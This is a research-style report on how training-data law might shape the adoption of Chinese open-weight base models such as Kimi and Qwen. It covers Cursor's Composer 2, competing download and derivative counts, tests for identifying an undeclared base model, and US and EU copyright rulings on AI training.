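# Training-data law and the choice of open AI base models

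## Base models, their derivatives and the law of training data

A base model is the model a developer starts from when building another one. Training a leading general-purpose AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Many companies and researchers therefore adapt a model that someone else has trained. Increasingly, that model is Chinese. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads over the year to August 2025.

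One possible explanation is that some countries' laws let developers copy more text, which might help them build better models or release them on easier terms. But the models may instead have spread because they were capable and cheap, for reasons that have little to do with copyright or privacy law. Whichever explanation is right, anyone who builds on a base model inherits the results of decisions that others made.

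### What Cursor did not choose

Cursor, a US company that makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor's launch material did not mention Kimi (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). Moonshot then said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through a platform run by Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership. Moonshot had also put Kimi K2.5's weights online for anyone to download.

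Cursor's team compared several candidates and names three, all from Chinese labs: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi scored 83.2% on a test of coding knowledge, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better on the other two tests, which measured how well a model tracks a file through many edits and predicts Cursor's private code. The team picked Kimi for its generally strong performance and for considerations "such as its efficiency in our infrastructure". It lists no legal criterion, though law could have helped determine which good models were available to compare.

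Cursor had no say over Kimi's training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's public description, reports training on about 15 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or image) on top of an earlier model but lists no sources. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) leaves the entries for training data blank. Cursor also did not choose the law under which Moonshot collected that data, or the training in conduct that Moonshot gave the model afterwards. The Index found only the finished model online, so Cursor's training was added to Moonshot's unless Moonshot privately supplied an earlier version.

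Cursor again used Kimi K2.5 as the base model for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article lists Cursor's own added training data as undisclosed too.

### How developers make a model and remake it

A language model consists largely of weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights each time the network predicts the text badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as "particularly sensitive" to policies on access to computing power or training data, so it is the natural place to look for an effect of copyright law.

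Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. The developer may train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Fine-tuning in general is further training on a smaller set of examples, and anyone with the weights can do it.

How much of the base model remains in a derivative depends on how the derivative is made. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes how the US legal-AI company built a model on Moonshot's later Kimi K3 using about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Harvey used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W in place and adds a correction, BA, to it. In Harvey's model, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. For a square matrix 7,168 numbers on a side, the width of Kimi K2.5, B and A would together contain about 918,000 numbers, less than 2% of the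 51 million in W.

A correction of that size can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Harvey's model completed almost twice as many unseen tasks on the company's main legal benchmark as the unmodified Kimi K3. But a developer who trains and tests a model on contracts learns little about how it answers a question about Taiwan.

Other derivatives involve even less new training. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, often by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who repackage base models in such ways for other users. A product may therefore be several steps removed from the company that gathered the original data.

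An open-weight model has weights that others can download and run. Longpre and colleagues follow the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, in reserving "open source" for models that also come with detailed information about their training data. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Pretrained version or chat version

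The term "base model" has two senses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for the direct product of pretraining. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush applies it to Kimi K2.5, a finished model that already converses and follows instructions. The wider sense, which covers any model a developer starts from, fits how companies work, but a derivative inherits different things from each kind of base.

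A developer who starts from a purely pretrained model inherits the knowledge, gaps in knowledge, balance of languages and associations between ideas that came from the first developer's training text. A developer who starts from a chat version also inherits the first developer's decisions about tone, refusals and sensitive subjects. If a derivative of a purely pretrained model gives slanted political answers, the slant must come from the pretraining text or the second developer's work. With a chat version, it could also come from the first developer's post-training.

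Often there is no choice between a base model and an instruction-tuned one. On Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, Moonshot lists separate "Base" and "Instruct" versions of Kimi K2, but only one version each of Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. The boundary is also blurring within training itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes open-source models trained with no division between the middle and final stages, and with chat-format examples mixed into ordinary pretraining text. A "pretrained" model built that way has already been trained on a good deal of chat.

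One model can also influence another without sharing weights, and a family tree that records only weights would miss this. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The *K2-Horizon* team used Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model to write tasks and worked examples for their own models, and Harvey used Kimi 2.6, a Moonshot model, to grade the work of the model it was training.

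Legal duties tend to stay with the first developer. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, under European Commission guidelines a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The guidelines' indicative threshold is about a third of the original training compute. A modification like Harvey's almost certainly falls far below that. A European law firm using the resulting model would depend on Moonshot's documentation for most of what it could learn about the training data.

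### Three bodies of law

Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying, and a developer who assembles a training set copies everything in it. Copyright is territorial, so whether the developer needs permission depends on the country where the copying is done. US courts apply fair use, a doctrine that weighs four factors. The European Union and Japan have text and data mining exceptions, which allow copying for automated analysis, and the EU's general exception lets owners opt out. The South China Morning Post attaches a machine-readable opt-out to an article by Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. The article's metadata sets a "reservation" field to 1 and links to the newspaper's terms.

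Personal-data law protects the people a text is about, whoever wrote it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs a legal ground for processing information about identifiable people, even when the information is already public. A licence from the publisher is not enough, because the publisher cannot waive the rights of the people it wrote about.

Content rules concern what the text contains. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services, for example, forbid output that incites subversion of the state. A developer who offers a chatbot to the Chinese public therefore has a reason to filter the pretraining text as well as to train the model to refuse some requests. A country can be strict about content without being strict about copyright, so a developer might run little legal risk by training on a pirated novel and much more by training on a political history.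 Ranking countries on a single scale from "loose" to "strict" is therefore misleading.

Each of these bodies of law can differ as written, as enforced and as feared. Law as written is the text of statutes and regulations. Law as enforced is what courts and regulators do with that text, including the suits they hear, the fines they impose and the violations they leave alone. Law as feared is what a developer's managers and lawyers expect to happen to them, which can be harsher or milder than the law as written or enforced. A company may drop a dataset that a court would have allowed, or keep one that the statute plainly forbids because nobody has ever sued over it.

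Developers choose data before any judge has ruled on it, so their choices depend mostly on what they fear the law will be. That fear is harder to observe than statutes and judgments, which are public. Evidence of it has to come from internal messages, abandoned datasets, or releases that exclude a country. Developers may keep training data secret because they fear lawsuits, since rightholders can't easily sue over copying they can't see, but they could equally be protecting trade secrets.

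### From law to inherited traits

The legal explanation, together with the question of inheritance, comes to five claims. Each could fail separately.

1. **Law affects the data that developers use.** The best evidence would be a developer who drops or adds a source when a rule changes, or similar companies in different countries whose training sets differ along legal lines. If developers everywhere take the same web pages and the same shadow libraries (sites that distribute copyrighted books without permission), the claim is in trouble, however much the statutes differ. Non-disclosure makes either finding hard to get.

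2. **Data affects quality.** To test this, researchers can train two models with the same design and computing budget, one with the legally doubtful material and one without. A lasting gap supports the claim. It weakens if licensed, public-domain or machine-written text closes the gap, or if post-training does. Cursor's team supplies a partial clue: it gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, and the versions that predicted code better also did better after identical reinforcement learning. So differences from pretraining can survive later training. But the team varied the amount of training, and the legal status of the data did not enter into it.

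3. **Law affects where developers release weights, and on what terms.** A developer who withholds a model from one territory, cites a particular law, and releases it there once the law changes would be strong support. Identical releases everywhere would count against. Restrictive terms prove little alone, because many are commercial. Kimi K3's licence, The Next Web reports, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, and Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, points out that Meta's licence for its Llama models has a restrictive commercial clause of its own.

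4. **Quality and terms affect adoption.** If this holds, developers should move towards better or more freely licensed models when size, price and release date are alike. They might instead follow price, or stay with whatever their software already supports. Cursor's choice fits partly, since test scores and running efficiency both counted, but with only Chinese models among the named candidates it can't show why an American one lost. Sharma stresses cost and control as the reasons governments adopt Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap", as Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, reports in China's state-run Global Times.

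5. **Adoption spreads the base's traits.** Here the useful experiment gives two different bases the same fine-tuning and checks whether the resulting models still differ in the way their bases did. If ordinary fine-tuning erases the difference, little spreads. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because two unrelated models can share web text or a distillation teacher.

Training-data law can affect the adoption of base models in two ways. It can change the training data and therefore the quality of the model, which matters for adoption only if claims 1, 2 and 4 all hold, or it can change the terms of release, which requires only claims 3 and 4. The first is more likely to fail because it depends on three claims. Someone who is 70% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 34% confident in all three. A claim can also be true but describe an effect too small to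 matter, for example if the forbidden books improve a model by less than a few months of ordinary engineering would.

The fifth claim does not depend on the first four. Chinese content rules could shape how thousands of derivative models answer political questions even if differences in copyright law did not influence developers' choice of those base models.

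## How use of base models is counted and what the counts show

No one has a complete record of which base models developers use. The evidence comes from four partial sources: requests for files on Hugging Face, labels on the models people upload there, text that passes through one large reseller of model access, and the methods researchers report in papers. Chinese models gained ground quickly on all four in 2025 and 2026. How much they gained, and who appears to be adopting them, depends heavily on what each count includes.

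### What Hugging Face counts as a download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed count of language models. It tracks about 1,500 models released since ChatGPT and excludes systems that do not produce text, such as image generators. Its main measure is downloads from Hugging Face, where a download means any request to the servers that store a model's files.

Download counts defined this way can overstate or understate use. A software project that downloads a model afresh for every automated test can add thousands of downloads without anyone reading the output. The count also records only one download when a company serves a million customers from its own stored copy. Cloud providers keep their own copies too, and the count leaves out other platforms such as China's ModelScope.

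Automated traffic can account for most of a model's downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses but that is repeatedly downloaded by tests of vLLM, a program for running models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, says that a small model that converts sentences into numbers for search had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. All the Chinese language models in *The ATOM Report* together had fewer downloads in over two years.

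Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records, which let them correct for some of this. They counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads and, for many of their results, ignored downloads made more than a year after a model appeared. The one-year rule leaves out real use of some older models. Meta's Llama, for example, still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives after a year in which Meta released little.

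Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from August 2025 onwards, when they switched to their own daily records. In their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, within weeks of that switch. Some of the gap that has opened since may therefore come from spikes that the older method would have removed. The crossover itself is less doubtful, because Longpre and colleagues, who corrected their data differently, also found Chinese models ahead over the year to August 2025.

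### Why China's share is 56% on one count and 41% on another

Lambert and Brand assign each model to the region where its developer has its headquarters. From November 2023 to March 2026 they count 1.15 billion downloads for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. Those add up to 2.04 billion, so China's share is 56%, the US share 36% and Europe's 8%. (They also give a total of over 3 billion for their tracked models in the same period, which does not match the regional sum.)

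Hugging Face (2026) reports in its spring survey of the platform that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the US share as 36.5%.

The shorter period does not explain the lower figure. In Lambert and Brand's count, total downloads between March 2025 and March 2026 grew by 1.05 billion for Chinese models, 546 million for US models and 98 million for European models. China therefore had 62% of the year's downloads, so comparing similar periods widens the gap between the two figures from 15 percentage points to 21.

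The two counts differ because they cover different models. Hugging Face includes every kind of model, and more than a fifth of the year's downloads went to models from countries other than China and the US or from people and groups with no clear national base. Lambert and Brand include only language models from a list of organisations in three regions. Among Chinese and American models alone, China's share is 53% in Hugging Face's count and 66% in Lambert and Brand's. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from older American models that classify text and images or convert them into numbers for search. Lambert and Brand exclude these models, which Longpre and colleagues found account for many of Hugging Face's all-time downloads.

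In Longpre and colleagues' own figures, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. Most of the rest went to unaffiliated users and international online groups, including 16.4% to one group, lmstudio-community. That group repackages other developers' models, and a download of its compressed copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models is counted here under the group, not Alibaba.

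| Count | China | US | Everyone else | China's share of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 8% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand, March 2025 to March 2026 | 62% | 32% | 6% | 66% |
| Hugging Face, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 22.5% | 53% |
| Longpre and colleagues, models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | 16% | 67% | 52% |

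China leads the US in every row, by margins that range from small to large. Lambert and Brand's narrower selection is more relevant to a developer who wants a language model to build on, though their unfiltered recent data may overstate China's lead.

### Three totals for Qwen

Lambert and Brand count 942.1 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, which is 82% of China's total and about twice Llama's 476 million. The Qwen team's January total of 700 million, reported in China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), supports this count. The difference is about 242 million. Lambert and Brand count 153.6 million downloads in February, which leaves about 88 million for January, almost the same as their figure for December.

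In August 2026, Hugging Face's summer report put Qwen's downloads on its platform at about 2.045 billion for the first seven months of the year, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. That averages 292 million a month, nearly double Lambert and Brand's figure for February. Downloads may have kept growing, but part of the difference is probably that Hugging Face counts more models, since Alibaba also publishes Qwen models for search that Lambert and Brand do not track.

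Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of its AI models. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives the period as the past six months. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, gives the same period and attributes the number to Hugging Face. But *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), a China Daily article republished by a Chinese trade body, describes the number as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope.

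The figure of just over 3 billion downloads fits the other numbers better if it is a lifetime total. Downloads on Hugging Face came to 700 million up to January and 2.045 billion since, or about 2.75 billion in all, which would leave some 250 million for all other platforms. If the 3 billion covered only six months, other platforms would have had to supply nearly a billion downloads in that time.

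Several outlets compared the 3 billion with Hugging Face's figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, which cover one platform in 2026. The like-for-like comparison with Google is 2.045 billion to 418 million, or about five to one.

### Small models and adoption relative to size

Download totals favour publishers of popular small models, which cost little to run and are used in many automated tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights) account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The AI Wire reports that models under 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads across Hugging Face, while models over 100 billion have 1%.

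Qwen's lead comes largely from small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, is also that large.

To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric:

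RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m had t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in the same size class b had at the same age. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-ranked model with 1 to 5 billion parameters had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B's score was 4.8.

Some large American models do best on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 19.4 after two weeks, but its score had fallen to 11 by day 60. DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 throughout.

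Lambert and Brand take this as a sign of the relative popularity of US models, but the evidence is thin. GPT-OSS and Nemotron face little competition in their class, 100 to 250 billion parameters, where the tenth most downloaded model had only 3.5 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 39.4 million for the tenth among models of 1 to 5 billion parameters. And a Chinese model, GLM-5, scored 20.2 after 30 days in the largest class. Its successor GLM-5.3, released in September 2026, started more slowly, scoring 3.4 after a week compared with GLM-5's 5.9, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

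Still, developers adopted GPT-OSS, an American model, quickly and kept downloading it, which suggests that they haven't turned away from American models simply because they are American.

### Derivatives and the labels that identify them

Downloads do not show what people do with a model. The usual evidence for that is Hugging Face's "base_model" tag, which names a model's parent on its page. Uploaders fill in the tag themselves, and they can leave it out, get it wrong, or name an intermediary's copy instead of the original. This last problem is large. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer report as ranking Unsloth, an account that republishes other developers' models in forms ready for fine-tuning, as the third-largest source of derivatives.

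Counts of Qwen's derivatives vary almost as much as counts of its downloads. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model that tags Qwen. The summer report counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, against 82,506 for Google. Alibaba's own figure at the time was over 300,000. The newest count, from Hugging Face's autumn report, is above 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). That is about what the summer's daily rate would predict.

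Many of these models involve no new training. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of them. Of all models on the platform, derivative or not, 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in total.

Lambert and Brand leave out conversions of this kind and count only derivatives with more than five downloads, so their series is the better guide to what developers choose to build on. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and Qwen's share alone rose from 1% to 69%. Europe's share peaked at 58% in January 2024, when developers were building on the first models from the French company Mistral, and fell to 4% by February 2026. Meta's share fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% by February 2026.

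Qwen accounts for 69% of new derivatives and Chinese models as a whole for 70%, so DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the other Chinese labs together account for only about 1%. National copyright law can't explain that difference, because these labs work under the same law as Alibaba, Qwen's developer. The law may have helped all of them build good models, but something particular to Qwen, such as its range of small sizes, must explain why developers build on it so much more often.

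Longpre and colleagues measure this kind of dominance with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. It runs from near 0, for many tiny competitors, to 1, for a monopoly. Ten equal developers would give an index of 0.10. Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives contributes 0.48 by itself.

Longpre and colleagues found that downloads were already concentrated before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of the total. The three companies' share then fell as volunteers and online groups began adapting image generators. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new consolidation.

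The 70% figure covers derivatives made anywhere, including in China. The Global Times article *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a study of South Korea alone. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% had a Chinese base, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one. The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Nearly all the models with a Chinese base were again built on Qwen, which accounted for 864 of them.

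In the US, too, most open releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single connection and publishes how many tokens each one processes. Token counts reflect actual use more closely than download counts do. According to Lambert and Brand's figures, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

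OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most used open models each month. Meta's recorded share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August because no Llama model made the top ten, which doesn't mean that nobody used Llama. Shares can also change quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% of tokens by January 2026, while DeepSeek fell from 75.6% to 31.1% in seven months.

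Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but decided against it because they judged its user base and selection of models too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that customers can't get through another service. Lambert and Brand reply, in effect, that OpenRouter's figures show the same trend as downloads. Both can be right, because a biased sample can still show the correct trend.

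In the week of 3–9 August 2026, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of OpenRouter's 69 trillion tokens, or just under half, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*. That total appears to include closed models, so the lower share does not show a decline from the earlier 72.7%.

Token counts are indirect evidence of which base models developers choose. A customer who pays for DeepSeek's answers is using a finished model and may never build anything on it.

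### Models in research papers

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Authors mention many models that they never run, and some model names have other meanings ("Solar" usually refers to the sun), so Dunivin trained a classifier to separate use from mention. It agreed with the labels in its training data 89% of the time. This method identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model for research.

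Papers that use only one model family are the best evidence of preference, because a paper that compares models will include whichever ones are well known. In single-family papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Qwen reached 22.0%, while Llama had 8.6% and DeepSeek 3.0%. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of papers that use several families, nearly the same share as GPT.

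But much of this growth comes from China. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of the 2026 single-family papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model. The figure was 9.2% among papers with no observed link to China, judged by affiliations and authors' names. About twice as many of those papers, 18.5%, used an open-weight model from outside China.

That seems to conflict with the South Korean result. Publication delay may explain part of the difference, because a paper published in early 2026 often reports work done with the models of 2025, when the Chinese share in South Korea was still 22%. The two studies also cover different people. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face has chosen a base to build on, while a social scientist who uses a model to sort survey answers may take the one a colleague recommended. Counts based on other documents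 could differ again. Chinese models are nearly absent from US patents, for example.

Hugging Face's spring survey also found that developers tend to use models from their own region most. The global share of Chinese models therefore includes both Chinese developers' use and adoption abroad. The legal explanation is mainly about adoption abroad, where the evidence is more mixed than the global totals suggest.

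### Bases that nobody declares

These counts include very little of the use of base models in commercial products. Cursor sells Composer 2 inside its own editor and has not put the new weights on Hugging Face, so no tag links the model to Kimi K2.5. Cursor's customers do not go through OpenRouter, and the copy of Kimi that Fireworks AI ran for Cursor may have added only one download. An earlier Composer model was also fine-tuned from "a large Chinese MoE" (a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token), according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

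When a developer does not name the base model, outsiders who have both sets of weights can test for it by comparing them directly. If two developers trained their models independently from random starting points, the correlation between corresponding weights should be close to zero. For a matrix of 51 million weights, the size of the Kimi example in the previous section, it would typically be around 1 divided by the square root of 51 million, or 0.00014. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a base model and its derivative usually have a correlation close to 1.

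Trained weights are not independent random draws, so that formula overstates the certainty. A safer test uses the fact that a network's internal units have no natural order. If two models are unrelated, unit 37 in one should resemble unit 37 in the other no more than it resembles unit 512. The tester measures the similarity between the models, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the similarity is higher in the original order than in all of 999 random orders, the chance of that result with unrelated models is 1 in 1,000.

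A developer could try to hide a copy by shuffling its units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The tester would then have to match each unit to its closest counterpart before comparing. Heavy further training also weakens the signal.

Customers of a product like Composer see only its output, so a tester has to compare its answers with those of other models. Suppose the product chooses the same next word as the suspected base on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the same next word as the most similar unrelated model on 500. The gap is more than five times the standard error, far too large to be chance. But it doesn't prove that the product and the suspected base share weights, because distillation or shared training data could produce the same pattern. Outsiders often can't rule this out, since fewer developers disclose their training data.

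Composer 2 needs no such test, because both companies have confirmed its base.

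## What copyright law lets developers train on in each country

Building a training set involves copying, so a developer needs the owners' permission or a legal exception. US judges decide case by case whether the copying was fair use. The EU, Japan and Singapore have statutory exceptions for automated analysis, but their conditions differ widely. China, the UK, India, Australia and South Korea have no exception that clearly covers commercial training.

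The written law gives little support to the belief that Chinese developers can copy more freely than American ones, though the consequences of breaking the law give it somewhat more. The legal explanation for the rise of Chinese models usually starts from this belief.

### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no rule written for AI training. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Judges are more likely to favor a transformative use, which does something new with the work instead of replacing it, and less likely to favor a use that reduces the owner's sales.

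Stober and Dornis think the flexibility of fair use gives American companies an advantage over European ones. If their use is fair, American companies need no permission and don't have to delete their copies afterwards. But a developer may not find out whether its use was fair until years after training the model.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the developer of Claude for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately. He found that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use, but that downloading millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic had kept some of those books even after deciding not to train on them.

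*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes the ruling as approving training on lawfully obtained books. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it more broadly, as finding that training on copyrighted books wasn't illegal. Alsup doubted that downloading from a pirate site could ever be necessary for a later fair use, so a developer can't safely read the ruling as permission to train on pirated copies.

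In July 2026 another judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion over its pirated library, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. US law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per work in most cases, depending partly on how deliberate the infringement was. A trial could therefore have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to $72 billion. Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but can keep its models.

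Buying the books would have been far cheaper. A million printed books at $20 each cost $20 million plus scanning, which is little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. A university or a small start-up could not afford the books so easily.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta, in which thirteen authors had sued over the use of their books to train Llama. According to *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), from the case-tracking site PayAuthors, he found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm. Meta won because they had no evidence of that harm.

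Chhabria nevertheless thought the plaintiffs had neglected a strong argument, market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce so many new ones that sales of the originals fall, even if no new novel copies a line from an old one. He expected developers to lose many cases in which authors could prove this. Alsup had rejected much the same argument two days earlier. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors, which copyright law does not forbid.

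The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, but on unusual facts. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. They based thousands of the questions on headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. The passages graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

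On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stated that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it only returned existing passages.

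Developers of chatbots can't ignore the ruling on that ground alone. The court treated training as an intermediate step towards a commercial product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). A developer therefore needs a stronger defence than the fact that users never see the copied text. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with rightholders. But Ross competed for Westlaw's customers with a product that did the same job, whereas a general-purpose model rarely competes so directly with any one book or website.

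Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. If that is right, a developer should be free to copy a headnote that closely follows the judge's own words.

The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. But many American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so rightholders may try to sue there.

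A more relevant decision is pending in New York. In combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether training on books and news articles is fair use. By November he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). One group, which included the actor Cate Blanchett, argued that licences for AI training are workable.

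The US Department of Justice wants Stein to rule for the developers. It argues that an infringing output would not make a model's training unlawful (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). It also calls the market dilution theory "deeply flawed" because the alleged harm comes from works that do not infringe (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The US Copyright Office was more cautious in May 2025, when it concluded that training does not automatically qualify as fair use.

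Anthropic faces a similar decision over song lyrics. It argues that training on them is fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge called its fair-use arguments "slippery" at a hearing. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) counts eight new AI copyright cases that month.

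### The European Union's exception and its opt-out

The EU wrote its exceptions before chatbots became popular. Its 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations". Two articles then let people copy works for that purpose:

- Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. They may keep their copies, and owners can't opt out.
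- Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies. They may keep copies only as long as the mining requires, and they must leave out works whose owners have reserved their rights.

Both articles require lawful access to the works. A journal subscription meets this condition, and so does access through an ordinary public web page. Stober and Dornis read the condition loosely enough to cover pirated content that anyone can download without bypassing a barrier. A developer would be unwise to rely on this reading, because in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused to let an exception for private copying cover copies from unlawful sources, and it could easily reason the same way here.

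Stober and Dornis also doubt that either article covers generative AI. They argue that data mining extracts knowledge from a collection, whereas generative training produces a system whose outputs resemble the collection. They acknowledge that most European opinion is against them. The definition of data mining is broad, and the EU's later AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs made under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training those models.

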